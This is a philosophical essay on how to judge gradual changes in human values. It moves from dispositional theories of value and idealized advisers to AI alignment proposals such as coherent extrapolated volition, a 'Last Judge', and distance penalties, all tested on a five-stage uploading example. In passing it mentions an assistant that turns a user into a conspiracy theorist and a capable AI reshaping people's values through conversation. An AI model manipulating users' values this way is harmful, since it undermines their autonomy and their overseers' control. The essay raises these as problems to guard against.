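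*Dispositional Theories of Value* (Smith, Lewis and Johnston, 1989) discusses theories on which something is valuable if we would respond to it favourably under suitable conditions. Smith thinks such theories can solve a puzzle about moral motivation. Someone who judges that an act is right seems to be stating a belief, yet we expect her to have some motive to do it, and motives involve desires, which are different from beliefs. If her belief is about what she would desire under suitable conditions, it is easier to see why she would be irrational to hold it and feel no motive at all. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Smith argued that right acts are those that all of us would want done if we were fully rational, which assumes that we would come to agree.

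Lewis (1999), in *Dispositional theories of value*, defines a value as something we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions. Nolan (2021), in *What Would Lewis Do?*, explains that to value something is to desire to desire it, so a smoker who craves cigarettes but wishes he didn't does not value smoking. Nolan adds that conditions are ideal when we imagine the thing fully enough to be acquainted with it.

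In a gradual transformation, it is hard to say whom "we" covers. Nolan says this may depend on how widely people share the relevant dispositions, and that in the limiting case someone may be speaking only for himself. People at stage 0 could then truly say that physical closeness is a value, and the uploads could truly say that it isn't, because each group would be talking about its own dispositions. *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value* (Egan 2012) describes this lack of convergence as a recurring problem for dispositional theories. Lewis denied that different things would have been values if we had been differently disposed, but admitted that his theory comes "too close for comfort" to implying it.

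### Posthuman values that may already be ours

Bostrom uses Lewis's theory to answer people who think that pursuing a posthuman life means abandoning human values. As he reads Lewis, something is a value for you if you would want to want it if you were perfectly acquainted with it and thinking as clearly as possible. Some features of posthuman life might already pass this test, even though we neither want them nor wish that we did. If so, they are among our present values, but we haven't understood them yet. Transhumanists would then be helping humans realize their own ideals, not favouring posthumans over humans.

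He compares our position with that of chimpanzees, who can't understand human ambitions or philosophy. No human could read and perfectly remember every book in the Library of Congress, and we may be just as unable to form a realistic idea of what posthumans would care about. In the five-stage example, this would mean that people at stage 0 give life at stage 4 a score of −4 only because they can't appreciate it. If they were better acquainted with that life, they might agree with the people at stage 4 about its value.

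But as Bostrom says, we may lack the faculties needed for full acquaintance. We would then have to alter people before we could find out what they were disposed to value. Sand becomes transparent if someone melts it into glass, but that doesn't make sand transparent now. Similarly, if we rebuilt a person until she loved life as an upload, her love might be due more to the rebuilding than to any disposition she had before.

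The comparison with sand is too harsh for modest changes. If a surgeon restored a woman's hearing and she fell in love with music, we would naturally say that she had always been the kind of person who would love it, since the operation didn't change her emotions. Bostrom makes a related point when he argues that adding capacities threatens personal identity less than removing them does. But the more an alteration affects a person's emotions and judgment as well as her senses, the less we can infer about her old dispositions from her new preferences. Also, his argument shows only that some posthuman values *may* be ours. The same test might show that people at stage 0 would be horrified by life at stage 4 if they understood it properly.

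### One judge for every life

Connie Rosati's *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995) criticizes ideal advisers. Norlin's (1995) review describes two objections. One is that a person may not care about what her adviser cares about. Suppose someone freely points out her friends' faults. Her adviser needs empathy to understand how this feels to the friends, but if she lacks empathy herself, she may not care what her adviser wants. Similarly, a woman who hates chocolate has no reason to order a chocolate dessert just because an imaginary version of her is obsessed with it.

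An adviser who has outgrown the original self may not even wish it well. Many people say they would rather die than live with severe brain damage, and an adviser with a vastly better mind might feel the same about living as one of us. People at stage 0 would have good reason to ignore advice based on that attitude.

Rosati's other objection is that no single adviser could compare very different lives. Someone can taste liquorice ice cream and then peach without becoming a different person, but fully appreciating a life of close attention to other people takes a different character from fully appreciating a life of stubborn insensitivity. An adviser who could appreciate both would have to be so changeable that she had no personality of her own on which to base a preference.

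Sobel made a similar argument in 1994, using the example of first kisses. Someone who has experienced several possible first kisses can't find out what another would have been like for a person who had never kissed anyone. Similarly, an adviser who had lived through stages 1, 2 and 3 couldn't find out what a direct move from stage 0 to stage 4 would be like, because she could no longer experience it as a newcomer.

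A defender might have the adviser live each life in turn, forgetting the others, and then recover all the memories at once. But she would need some personality to compare them with. With the personality of stage 0, she might remember her joy as an upload the way people remember being drunk, while with that of stage 4, she might remember holding her children the way people remember a childhood craze. Her memories would be the same in either case, so the personality we gave her would probably determine her verdict.

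Norlin thinks Rosati has shown that such an adviser raises difficult problems, but not that she is impossible. He also suggests that "full information" could mean everything a person is capable of knowing instead of everything there is to know. An adviser who knows only that much would still be recognizably the same person. This version seems better, but it limits what the adviser can judge. People at stage 0 could probably learn enough to assess ageing treatments and perhaps brain implants, but they may be incapable of knowing what matters most about life as an upload.

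### Why improve the judge at all

David Enoch raised a more basic problem in *Why Idealize?* (2005). His target includes *subjectivists* about what is good for people, who hold that things are good for someone because she desires them. Sobel sets out Enoch's comparison with a watch. A new battery can make a watch keep more accurate time because the correct time doesn't depend on the watch. But if the correct time were by definition whatever the watch showed, a new battery couldn't make the watch more accurate. Likewise, if our desires make things good, it is hard to see what would be wrong with the desires we actually have.

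Enoch concludes that subjectivists face a dilemma. If they rely on people's actual desires, they get absurd results, such as the conclusion that the woman should marry her sweetheart. If they rely on improved desires, they seem to be choosing the improvements to get answers they already believe on other grounds. They can reply that people do try to inform themselves before deciding what is good for them. Enoch thinks the best explanation of this is that people believe, perhaps falsely, in values that don't depend on their desires. He allows that subjectivists are in a better position if they admit they are revising our ordinary idea of value, as Sobel says Brandt, Railton and Lewis did.

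Sobel replies that the improvements are meant to help the judge track something independent of her desires, but only what each option would be like. He compares this to a careful test of someone's favourite ice cream. The testers clear her palate between flavours, vary the order and make sure she is equally hungry each time. They do this so that she tastes what is really there, and they don't need to know which flavour she ought to prefer. Someone who wants an option only because she has a false picture of it really wants the thing she imagines.

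Enoch continued the argument in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. According to the abstract of a University of Michigan talk, Dale Dorsey instead holds that subjectivists should idealize people's attitudes, but not in the way most subjectivists suppose.

Sobel's reply seems right about ice cream, and it explains why we should correct someone's mistaken picture of uploading before asking what she thinks of it. It is a much weaker reason to make the judge cleverer, calmer or more compassionate, except where she needs these qualities to form an accurate picture. It also faces a problem when an option changes the person who chooses it. Tasting ice cream doesn't change the taster. But if eating pineapple altered people's tongues so that they loved it, an accurate forecast of their enjoyment wouldn't show whether pineapple suited the tongues they had before.

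### Carlsmith's three problems

In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith (2021) came to doubt that a person's idealized values could be an authoritative standard for her, though he had long regarded something like this kind of subjectivism as his best guess about ethics. He contrasts people with Clippy, an imaginary robot whose programmers have written "maximize paperclips" into a particular slot. We could make Clippy more knowledgeable and check that the slot hadn't changed, but we wouldn't need to idealize Clippy to learn its values, because we could just read the slot. Carlsmith thinks humans have no such slot, so idealizing people partly creates the values that it seems to uncover.

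To show how strange the result might be, he imagines "galaxy Joe", a version of himself with full information and a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe's ideal world consists of light bouncing around tiny mirrored machines that compute something the original Joe can't understand. Galaxy Joe says it is a bit like happiness, though probably not conscious. The original Joe could instead create a world of happy puppies, but galaxy Joe warns him that this would be a terrible mistake. The original Joe can't tell whether galaxy Joe has seen something precious or lost his way.

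The problem of circularity arises when we ask which ways of improving a person count. A blow to the head can change her values, but nobody thinks it makes her a better judge. Carlsmith considers three ways to pick out the right procedure:

- We could look for one that is best whatever the person thinks. But all the facts in the world won't tell her how to resolve a conflict between a principle and an intuition.
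- We could use the procedure she favours now, much as coherent extrapolated volition appeals to the people we wish we were. But she may be torn between procedures, or favour a bad one that locks in her present errors.
- We could use the procedure she would favour once idealized. But that is like choosing a voting system by holding a vote under the best voting system.

It also isn't enough that people approve of the procedure after going through it, because the procedure shaped the judgment they use to approve it. Carlsmith writes, "Self-ratification is too cheap." Adding more checks doesn't solve the problem for him, because he can always imagine a better procedure. If ten copies of him thought about each step for a thousand years, he would wonder why there weren't a hundred copies.

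The problem of indeterminacy is that equally good procedures for informing the original selves may give different answers. Someone may meet a partner who loves the Stoics, move to another state with her, and end up with values he wouldn't otherwise have had. A fully informed self's values might likewise depend on which book it read first.

Carlsmith calls the third problem *passivity*. Suppose a woman believes that she should do whatever she would do with full information. Once she has full information, her theory implies that she should do whatever she would do, but she would try to do what she should. She can escape this circle only by choosing without an ideal self to copy. Carlsmith thinks we are always in this position, and that we partly create our values by such choices. One of his friends was distressed that his own idealized self might turn out like Voldemort, the Harry Potter villain.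 Carlsmith thinks the friend is free to reject that self.

This is reassuring for the friend, but it lets the actual person decide, and the idealized self was supposed to correct that person. The Roman senator could learn that a wiser version of himself would condemn slavery, and he would be just as free to reject that version.

### The same facts in a different order

The five-stage example can show how much the order of learning might matter if we drop its assumption that everyone already knows what every life is like. Suppose people at stage 0 have only a rough idea of life as an upload, and score it at −4 on that basis. Teachers then give two groups of them the same facts.

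The first group starts by learning about the uploads' friendships and discoveries and comes to admire them. When they then learn that uploads don't miss physical closeness, they decide it may be less important than they thought, and they score stage 4 at +2. The second group learns about the loss of closeness first. The friendships and discoveries then seem like consolation prizes, and this group scores stage 4 at −9. Neither group changes its other scores.

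| What people at stage 0 have learned | Life at stage 0 | Life at stage 2 | Life at stage 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only a rough idea of uploads | 0 | +6 | −4 |
| All the facts, beginning with the discoveries | 0 | +6 | +2 |
| All the facts, beginning with the loss | 0 | +6 | −9 |

Both groups have full information and have reasoned without mistakes, yet they disagree about whether life as an upload is better than life at stage 0, so no further fact can settle the matter. Each can accuse the other's teachers of prejudicing their pupils. Even ten facts could be taught in 3,628,800 different orders, perhaps with a wide range of resulting scores.

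If we average the two groups with equal weight, we get (2 − 9)/2 = −3.5. If the first group has a share p of the weight, the average is 2p − 9(1 − p) = 11p − 9, which is positive when p is more than 9/11, or about 82%. Somebody would have to choose the weights for the different orders, just as Pettigrew's decision-maker has to choose weights for her different selves.

Both groups would rather stop at stage 2 than go on to stage 4, so if people at stage 0 could build a fence, the order of the lessons wouldn't affect where they put it. If they couldn't, they would have to decide whether to take the first step knowing that it led all the way to stage 4. The first group would take it, and the second would refuse.

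### Idealizing is itself a transformation

A person who has absorbed every relevant fact, imagined every life and reflected for centuries is very different from the person she was at the start, and may have changed more than people do between stage 0 and stage 1. To understand what uploads care about, she might need a better memory and faster thinking, which are the changes she is supposed to judge. If only someone very like an upload can appreciate an upload's life, the idealized judge from stage 0 will resemble the people at stage 4, who score the original life at −60. Asking her would then be much like judging from the final standpoint.

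We therefore have to ask who should judge the idealization, and we can again choose the values held before, during or after it. Carlsmith imagines an altruist who learns that a certain novel, which contains no falsehoods or logical errors, would turn him into an egoist. By his present values he shouldn't read it, but if he did, he would be glad that he had. If he decides by his present values which books belong in the process, he can exclude the novel, but the senator could exclude any book against slavery in the same way. If he decides by the values he would have after reading, he will approve of becoming an egoist. He could also read one chapter at a time and use the values he has after each to decide whether to read the next, but Armstrong's altruist went wrong through steps of that kind.

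People can imagine or simulate an idealized self without becoming it, so they lose nothing by doing so and can examine its conclusions before acting on them. But if they treat those conclusions as the standard, an imagined change of values has the same authority over them as a real one. If people at stage 0 obeyed an idealized self that loved uploading, they would go to stage 4 and lose what they now care about, just as if someone had changed their values first.

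### Trusting a slightly better self

Some of these problems are less serious if we don't need a precise answer. Carlsmith suggests that we might tolerate some indeterminacy, as we do with the word "bald". Few of his possible idealized selves seem likely to want to spend their lives eating bricks or torturing cats, so he can be fairly sure that these would be mistakes for him, even if those selves disagree about much else.

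Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, defends idealization more constructively in a comment on Carlsmith's post. He agrees that it doesn't work as a definition of what is good, but thinks it is a useful guide for people too busy competing or fending off catastrophe to work out what is good directly. They might trust a version of themselves who didn't face those dangers more than they trust themselves, and might also trust that version to choose the next improvement. He proposes "little baby steps each of which ratifies the next". Carlsmith agreed that it is reasonable to defer to such a version, including on how to continue.

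The library example shows why deferring can make sense even if the adviser's values are slightly different. Suppose the trustee who cares only about books is rushed. She picks the shelves, worth 10 to her, only 60% of the time, and otherwise opens the café by mistake, which is worth 0, so her expected score is 6. A calm adviser who cares only about visitors' comfort will always choose the armchairs, which score 9 by the trustee's values. The trustee should let the adviser decide, because she loses 1 point from the difference in values but gains 4 from avoiding mistakes.

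But if the adviser passes the decision to someone who cares only about company, the café will open and the trustee will get nothing. Christiano's baby steps in effect take the stepwise standpoint, so they carry the same risk. He seems aware of this, since he expects the simple version to lose its value quickly once a few steps have dealt with the most obvious and urgent problems. He also warns that even the early steps involve value judgments. A process meant to improve a group's thinking can change the balance of power within it, and something similar can happen between one person's conflicting desires.

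His method is most convincing when a step removes an obstacle to thinking without changing a person's motives. Someone who has slept well, or who no longer fears an attack, is probably a better judge of what she cared about yesterday. A step that makes her more altruistic or more intelligent is harder for her earlier self to check. People at stage 0 might therefore trust a long period of peace and study to improve their judgment of uploading, but be warier of implants meant to do the same.

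Carlsmith's trust in his imagined advisers also fades as they change. He sometimes imagines consulting a ghost version of himself that can travel anywhere in space and time and watch how different choices turn out, but isn't much cleverer than he is and can't alter its own mind. He would be inclined to listen if this ghost told him not to do something. If he lets the ghost copy itself, and the copies experiment on their minds and build a civilization, he still wishes them well but becomes less and less sure that their values are a guide to his. People deciding about a distant stage therefore face an uncomfortable trade-off, because the advisers who could best understand life at stage 4 are the ones they would have least reason to trust.

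## Tying extrapolation to present values

People at stage 0 may want their values to improve without letting an adviser they no longer understand decide the future. They could use an anchor, a rule that limits how far extrapolated or changed values may move from present ones. Most proposals for anchors come from arguments about what a very powerful AI should do.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

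In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) imagines a man, Fred, choosing between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Fred wants the diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky uses *volition* to mean what Fred would ask for if he knew where the diamond was, and thinks that someone who just hands him box A isn't helping him.

Yudkowsky proposes that the AI should do what humanity would wish for after four changes:

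- We know more, as Fred would if he knew where the diamond was.
- We think faster. Someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might find a much simpler way after another week's thought.
- We are more the people we wish we were. Suppose Fred wants to kill a man called Steve and says it is to protect others, but really hates him. If Fred believes that hatred never justifies killing, and hopes to outgrow his own, the killing isn't part of his volition.
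- We have grown up farther together. The AI models people influencing one another, because nobody develops values alone in a padded cell.

"Coherent" means that the AI acts only where these extrapolated wishes agree. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* gives the example of a population that doesn't want to be turned into paperclips but can't agree on pizza toppings. The AI should prevent the paperclips and leave the toppings alone. Yudkowsky would let a strong, clear preference held by 10% of people outweigh a minor, confused one held by 60%, so agreement isn't a majority vote. If nearly everyone at stage 0 would still reject a world without consciousness after reflection, but they would disagree about brain implants, the AI would rule out that world and leave people to decide about the implants.

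Yudkowsky uses three rough measures of how far to trust an extrapolation. *Spread* is the extent to which the answer depends on chance or on things nobody can predict, as with the two groups who learned the same facts about uploads in a different order and scored stage 4 at +2 and −9. When spread is high, the AI should keep people's options open. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as in someone who wouldn't want a banana if he had one but would complain if he didn't. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the present person. At a short distance she would readily agree, at a medium distance she would need a long education first, and at a long distance she would find the wish incomprehensible.

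The distance between us and our future selves matters more when we use their values to direct us than when we use them as a warning, so directing us takes much more agreement. Suppose our remote future selves would probably attach huge value to cheesecake, for reasons we can't grasp. Yudkowsky doesn't think that is a good reason to fill our lives with cheesecake, but it probably is a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have. Similarly, the uploads' score of −60 for present-day life might be a reason to keep uploading available, but not to push anyone into it.

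This rule would tie the extrapolation firmly to present values, but in the same essay Yudkowsky came to think that such rules shouldn't be built into the AI's starting instructions. If every change needs wide agreement, people may never agree to change that requirement, even if it is a bad one. He preferred to let humanity's extrapolated wishes rewrite the whole arrangement. The extrapolation therefore has to begin with people as they are, "from the foothills of your current self", but the formula doesn't limit how far it may go from there.

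Whose values count also depends on when people build the AI. Arbital recommends extrapolating everyone alive at the time and leaving out the dead, whom the living could choose to include later. A commenter there replies that one could argue equally well for including everyone who has ever lived, or people who would have lived in the future. Under Arbital's recommendation, an AI built at stage 3 would start from the values of stage 3, and those of stage 0 would count only if people at stage 3 wanted them to.

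### A judge who can only say yes or no

Inspecting the result before the AI acts on it is risky, but so is leaving it unchecked. Arbital imagines the ancient Greeks building such an AI. If they look at the future it has chosen, they may be horrified that it contains no glorious deaths in battle and overrule it. But if they refuse on principle to look, they may miss a fault that leads the AI to turn their world into paperclips.

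Yudkowsky imagines Americans in 1800 looking at America in 2000. Abolitionists might be glad that slavery had ended, but most would recoil from interracial marriage and might wonder whether abolition was a good idea if it led there. He expects any good future to contain something that horrifies us, because things will have got better. Someone who must accept or reject a future as a whole may therefore reject an improvement she wants because it comes with one she doesn't yet understand.

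He considers appointing a *Last Judge*, chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness, who looks at the predicted outcome and answers only 1 or 0. Arbital suggests putting the judge in a room with explosives that go off if the answer is 0, so that no other information gets out. The judge can prevent a disaster but can't ask for a future she would like better.

If the programmers try again after each refusal, though, a judge can steer the outcome by rejecting every attempt until she sees one she likes. Choosing among three attempts gives her log₂3 ≈ 1.6 bits of influence, and choosing among sixteen gives her 4. Yudkowsky would allow about three attempts. He thinks needing more would show that the team was incompetent.

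Limiting the judge's answer to one bit does not limit what the judge sees. Arbital warns that a simulated future might contain things that could manipulate anyone who looked at it. Yudkowsky says that a refusal would leave humanity no worse off than before. That is true if humanity would otherwise stay where it is, but if it was already drifting towards stage 4, the refusal would let the drift continue.

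### A penalty for distance

In *Values determined by "stopping" properties*, Armstrong criticizes stopping rules that consider only the final situation. He suggests penalizing an extrapolation for moving too far from the original values.

One of his reasons appears in the comments on Armstrong's *Mahatma Armstrong* (2013), the post about the altruist who ends up wanting to destroy all life. He says the process would be flawed if ten trillion different starting points led to only a thousand endpoints, because the outcome would depend more on how people reflected than on what they had cared about. Another commenter replied that this is normal in a search for something good, since there may be far fewer satisfactory endpoints than starting points. That reply is fair if we already have reason to think the endpoints are satisfactory. Otherwise, a small number of endpoints could equally mean that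 reflection had removed most of what people valued.

In the Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), Armstrong was asked why present preferences should have this privilege. He answered that his future preferences could be almost anything. Under enough pressure he might become a Nazi, and in other circumstances a saint. He needs criteria to decide which future selves to listen to, and these have to come at least partly from what he values now. He would accept averaging his present preferences with those of "reasonable" future selves if he could say what made them reasonable.

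The five-stage example shows how a penalty might work. People at every stage score the next one at +5. If the scores of different stages share a scale, an AI could extrapolate people's values one stage at a time, subtract a penalty for each move away from stage 0, and stop when the penalty is larger than the gain.

The rule doesn't work if every step adds the same penalty, because a penalty of less than 5 per step allows every step and one of more than 5 forbids even the first. The total penalty has to grow faster than the distance does. It could be w × j² at stage j, where w is a weight that someone has to choose. The four steps would then add penalties of w, 3w, 5w and 7w.

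| Weight w | Penalty added by each step | Where the extrapolation stops | Score given by people at stage 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5, 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 | Stage 4 | −4 |
| 0.8 | 0.8, 2.4, 4, 5.6 | Stage 3 | +3 |
| 1.2 | 1.2, 3.6, 6 | Stage 2 | +6 |
| 2 | 2, 6 | Stage 1 | +5 |

Unlike a fence, the penalty doesn't depend on people at later stages agreeing to stop, because the AI applies it while still working out what to do. But the AI stops in a good place only if the weight is suitable. If people at stage 0 knew all the scores, they could pick 1.2, or simply ask for stage 2. If they don't know what the later lives are like, they have to choose a weight without knowing whether it is suitable.

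### Measuring how far values have moved

In the example, we can measure distance by counting stages, but real values don't come with numbers. Armstrong admits that our starting values are poorly defined, but thinks we can still make rough comparisons. An agent that cares only about making paperclips is very far from us, one that cares only about money is quite far, and recognizable humans doing recognizably human things are much closer.

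Kaj Sotala, the commenter who wouldn't mind if his descendants gave up literature and sex, doubts that distance from present values is the right thing to worry about. Suppose a person's values are positions on a hundred scales, and she cares a great deal about the first ten and hardly at all about the rest. Her values could drift without limit on the other ninety without her losing anything important. To know which changes matter, we need her views about which of her values to protect, and a measure that relied on those views wouldn't be neutral.

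Sotala also shows how the choice of measure can decide the answer. The *Jaccard distance* between two sets is the share of all their members that the sets don't have in common. Suppose someone values music, friendship and fairness. One successor keeps all three and takes up seven new interests, so the two have three values in common out of ten and the distance is 7/10. Another successor stops caring about fairness but keeps the other two values, so the distance is 1/3. On this measure the first successor has changed more than twice as much as the second. Sotala agrees that the Jaccard distance is probably a poor choice, but says he doesn't know of a good one.

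The same exchange produced d(U,V), the measure of loss used in the library example. An anchor that always measured d from the first goal would register the café as a large loss, even though each step toward it looked minor. But it would count only what the original values lose. If weighted heavily enough, it would amount to judging by the initial values again, and the Roman senator could use it to show that his successors had gone much too far in accepting abolition.

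What d measures also depends on how many resources different goods require. Another commenter compares simple pleasure with a full human life. Suppose future people spend all their resources on simple pleasures. If a unit of pleasure takes a thousandth of the resources that a unit of the fuller life does, they must value the fuller life at less than a thousand times as much as the pleasure. If it takes a millionth, they might value the fuller life at hundreds of thousands of times as much and still choose pleasure. Their values could then be close to ours, though their world would look just as strange.

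Even without a neutral measure of distance, a distance penalty can exclude the paperclip-maker, because nearly any measure puts it far away. The penalty helps much less with a person who has lost interest in physical closeness and gained a love of mathematics, which is the sort of change people at stage 0 would have to judge.

### Limits on steering and persuasion

Armstrong's second remedy is to design the extrapolation so that no agent can steer it to its own advantage. Otherwise, an AI that finds out what people value by asking them may learn to ask in ways that produce convenient answers, just as Bob's assistant benefited from turning him into a conspiracy theorist.

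He says this would replace a targeted process with a random walk, which removes one major problem but not all. Random moves usually cover much less ground than moves that all go one way, as in the game of undercutting by pennies. But a random walk has no tendency to return, so over a long enough time it can still end up anywhere. The remedy also wouldn't have saved Armstrong's altruist, who steered himself, or the players who undercut each other down to zero, since none of them was aiming for where they ended up.

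Others have suggested limiting the means of persuasion, for example by forbidding coercion and allowing only relaxed conversation. Armstrong doubts this would work. We would first have to define "coercion" and "relaxed conversation" for a machine, and if we could do that, we would already be close to solving the larger problem. These limits also work between humans partly because humans aren't very good at changing each other's deepest values by talking. A much more capable AI might be able to do so in a relaxed conversation.

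### A cap on the number of steps

A commenter under *Mahatma Armstrong* proposes letting the extrapolation run for only two or three steps, so that a person could change but couldn't drift anywhere horrifying. She could later raise or lower the limit if her extrapolated self, still within it, approved.

Under this rule, the result depends on what counts as a step. If people in the five-stage example may move only one stage at a time, a cap of two steps takes them to stage 2, where people at stage 0 would most like to be. If they may instead move directly to whichever life they like best, people at stage 0 choose stage 2, people at stage 2 choose stage 4, and the same cap lets them reach the last stage. A designer would therefore have to limit the size of each step as well, which would require a measure of distance.

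The provision for changing the cap is also a weakness, because the self who decides whether to raise it has already taken two or three steps and may see no reason to stop there.

### Keeping the original and asking its permission

If nobody can say how far is too far, people could keep a copy of the original self and let it veto changes. One commenter on the altruist suggests that Armstrong 2 should have to plead his case to Armstrong 1 before anyone moves on to Armstrong 3. The commenter points out that nothing requires us to delete Armstrong 1, and argues that he is the only possible basis for keeping the sequence coherent. Armstrong says something similar in the interview: a better ideal might be to become what he, his idealized self and that self's idealized self would all think good.

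The effect of a veto depends on what people at stage 0 may refuse. Suppose they may block any result that they score below 0. They score stage 3 at +3 and stage 4 at −4, so the change stops at stage 3. People at stages 1 and 2 would accept this too, since they score stage 3 at +6 and +5. But people at stage 0 would rather have stopped at stage 2, which they score at +6. If they may also block any move that makes things worse by their own values, they will refuse to move on to stage 3, and the change stops at stage 2. The first rule protects them from a loss compared with where they started, while the second gives them the outcome they score highest.

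The main objection is that the veto protects bad values as easily as good ones. The commenter who suggested the cap proposed it because a profoundly racist person would never accept a non-racist version of his values. Another reader imagines children who foresee that as adults they will care more about work and less about play, and who set out to solve the "problem of growing up".

Some of these refusals come from mistaken beliefs. Someone replied that adults mostly attend to work and money in order to keep the life they enjoyed as children, so a child who understood this might object less. A racist might also change his mind if he knew more about the people he despised. We could therefore ask the original to hear the evidence and arguments before deciding. One reader who favoured such a debate accepted that some racists would remain unconvinced, and that their extrapolated values would have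 to stay racist. If we respect the veto only when it gives the answer we want, we are judging the change by our own values.

Armstrong also thinks most people would reject any account of their own preferences that a computer worked out for them, however good, simply because it came from outside. He considers this preference legitimate but can't build it into the system, because people would most like an account that nobody imposed on them.

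Letting the original hear arguments creates the opposite danger, because a much cleverer successor may be able to talk him round whether or not the change is good. One proposal is to correct every factual error and forbid anything that either side would regard as brainwashing if he knew all the facts. Another reader suggests a text-only channel that carries only if-then statements with probabilities attached, though he isn't sure that this would prevent hypnosis, or that many racists would change their minds that way. But an original who hears very little is likely to refuse improvements. The people at stage 0 who keep the key to a fence would face the same difficulty in deciding how much to hear, though they could start with neighbours at stage 1, who aren't yet much cleverer than they are.

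### Trials with a way back

An original who is wary of clever arguments might prefer to see how a change works in practice. She could try it in a *sandbox*, a closed setting where the changed version of her can't affect anything outside. After a fixed time she would return to her earlier state, with a record of what the changed version had thought and done, and decide whether to make the change again. She would be judging by her old values, as people do when they return to stage 0 after trying a later stage.

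A short trial will show the harm if someone makes herself fearless and starts walking into traffic. Gandhi's hundred pills do their damage slowly, and he would seem much the same a week after taking any one of them. A trial might have to last decades to reveal that sort of drift, and a society can't easily return to its earlier state after a century. The changed person may also have made friends and plans in the sandbox and may not want to disappear.

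The result of each trial also depends on which stage people return to before judging it. If they return only to the stage just before the change, people at stage 3 will try life as uploads, come back, and approve it at +5, just as people at every earlier stage approved the next one. If they return to stage 0, they will refuse stage 4. So trials with rollback limit the whole change only if someone preserves the stage 0 state and uses it to judge every trial.

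### When the starting values are bad

These rules tie the outcome to somebody's present values, so they can do only as much good as those values allow. Users of the forum LessWrong have debated how much this matters when the starting point is a single person's values. Habryka's *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad* (2026) argues that almost any human, including many we would call evil, would create a good future if they no longer had to defend their power and could learn and reflect as much as they liked. Habryka was objecting to people who would risk an uncontrolled AI by racing a rival country to build advanced AI, in order to stop a dictator from controlling the future.

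Habryka thinks that dictators do many cruel things because they must buy off cronies and crush rivals to survive, and that their position selects more for competence than for cruelty. They have friends, love some people and share most people's sense of beauty. Habryka concedes that a vengeful ruler might torture his enemies forever, but thinks it would take an unusual mind to create trillions of new people to torture. Habryka doesn't assume that all minds reach the same morality, and allows that even humans might end up far apart, but claims that the futures humans shaped would be much better than an empty universe or one shaped by inhuman values.

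Critics replied that some people enjoy power over others for its own sake. One said that a religious zealot might lose his faith on learning all the facts and still want hell to exist, because punishing the wicked had become part of his idea of justice. The same critic suggested that a selfish ruler might not want to fill the universe with flourishing people. He might hoard its resources to prolong his own life and keep only a small circle around him, and cruelty within that circle could then outweigh whatever good there was. Habryka answered that most people want children, and want their children to have children, which would eventually fill the universe. On cruelty, he put his confidence in Putin's case above 90%, but accepted that such traits might be more common than he thought.

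Neither side has much evidence, since nobody has watched a person reflect under these conditions. If reflection tends to remove cruelty, a tight anchor to a cruel person's present values would prevent that improvement, but if cruelty usually survives reflection, a loose anchor won't help, and the choice of whose values to start from matters more.

The order of events may also matter. Suppose the Roman senator could learn every relevant fact and alter his own mind. If he learned the facts first, he might stop approving of slavery. If he altered his mind first, he might make his approval permanent, so that no fact could change it. In Yudkowsky's terms, his volition would have a wide spread. It seems sensible to require him to learn the facts before altering his mind, but he may need to reason better to understand them, and improving his reasoning would already alter his mind.

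Starting from everyone's values avoids depending on one person, but a small minority can still do great damage if the method of combining them is poor. In a 2023 note on the Arbital page, Yudkowsky credits Thomas Cederborg with finding such a flaw in a proposal of Bostrom's. People's representatives bargain over the future, and if they fail to agree, one person chosen at random decides for all of them. Suppose 1% of people would create hell for everyone else, and that hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. For the others, the expected value of failing to agree is

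0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01

which is worse than having no future at all. The 1% could therefore demand almost everything in return for not creating hell. Yudkowsky accepts that this is a decisive reason not to bargain from that starting point.

Arbital also considers what to do if most people turn out to be selfish after reflection and would happily vote for a world in which they could own artificial people as slaves. It proposes letting the people who helped build the AI approve or reject the result, but not amend it. If they reject it, the AI tries again, leaving out the parts of anyone's extrapolated mind that would ignore other people's wishes if given unchecked power. If they reject that too, the AI shuts down.

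But the contributors who vote are extrapolated too. If the process would turn everyone into something like Armstrong 7, their extrapolated selves would presumably vote for a world of undisturbed rocks. The Last Judge is an ordinary person who hasn't been through the process, so she might be horrified by slavery or by the rocks, but she might be just as horrified by something harmless, as many people in 1800 were by interracial marriage.

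## Judging how values changed instead of where they ended

An anchor limits how far values may move, regardless of the cause. Several philosophers instead judge a change by how it happened. If it happened in the right way, perhaps we can accept it without first siding with the people at its start or those at its end.

We can test the idea on two imaginary populations that both go from stage 0 to stage 4. In the first, the persuaded, people watch neighbours who have gone ahead, argue about what they see, try each change before committing to it, and stay behind if they prefer. In the second, the conditioned, a government secretly drugs the water and trains children with rewards and punishments until everyone wants the next stage.

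If both populations give exactly the scores in the five-stage table at every stage, anyone who judges only by these scores has to treat the two histories alike. Carroll and colleagues found the same difficulty with Bob and Diana. Yet most of us would say that the government wronged the conditioned population and that nobody wronged the persuaded one.

### Three people who come to love jazz

Ammann calls the difference between objectionable and unobjectionable value change one of *legitimacy*. In one of her examples, Daniel is so bored at a jazz concert that he falls asleep, but he suspects the music has something valuable in it that he can't yet hear. He spends several weeks listening closely and going to more concerts, and eventually loves it. Elsa also starts out indifferent to jazz, but she joins a cult that venerates it and uses psychological pressure and mind-altering drugs to make its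 members love it too. Both end up loving jazz, so if Elsa's change is objectionable and Daniel's isn't, the reason can't be anything about jazz.

She borrows the word "legitimacy" from political philosophy, where it concerns the procedures of institutions. Her criterion is how far a person determines the process of change themselves, including whether they can still "course-correct" by slowing, halting or redirecting it. Daniel could have stopped going to concerts at any time. Elsa may have gone freely to her first meetings, but the cult then exploited her psychology in ways that took away her control of the process.

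Many cases fall in between. Finley has no opinion about jazz until a recommender system starts showing them videos about it, and within weeks they are obsessed. Nobody forced Finley to watch, but Finley wasn't looking for anything in jazz, and the company chose the videos largely to make money. Ammann presents her criterion as a starting point and still wants to test it on parenting and education. Those cases matter for a transformation lasting centuries, because much of the change will come through upbringing, which children don't choose.

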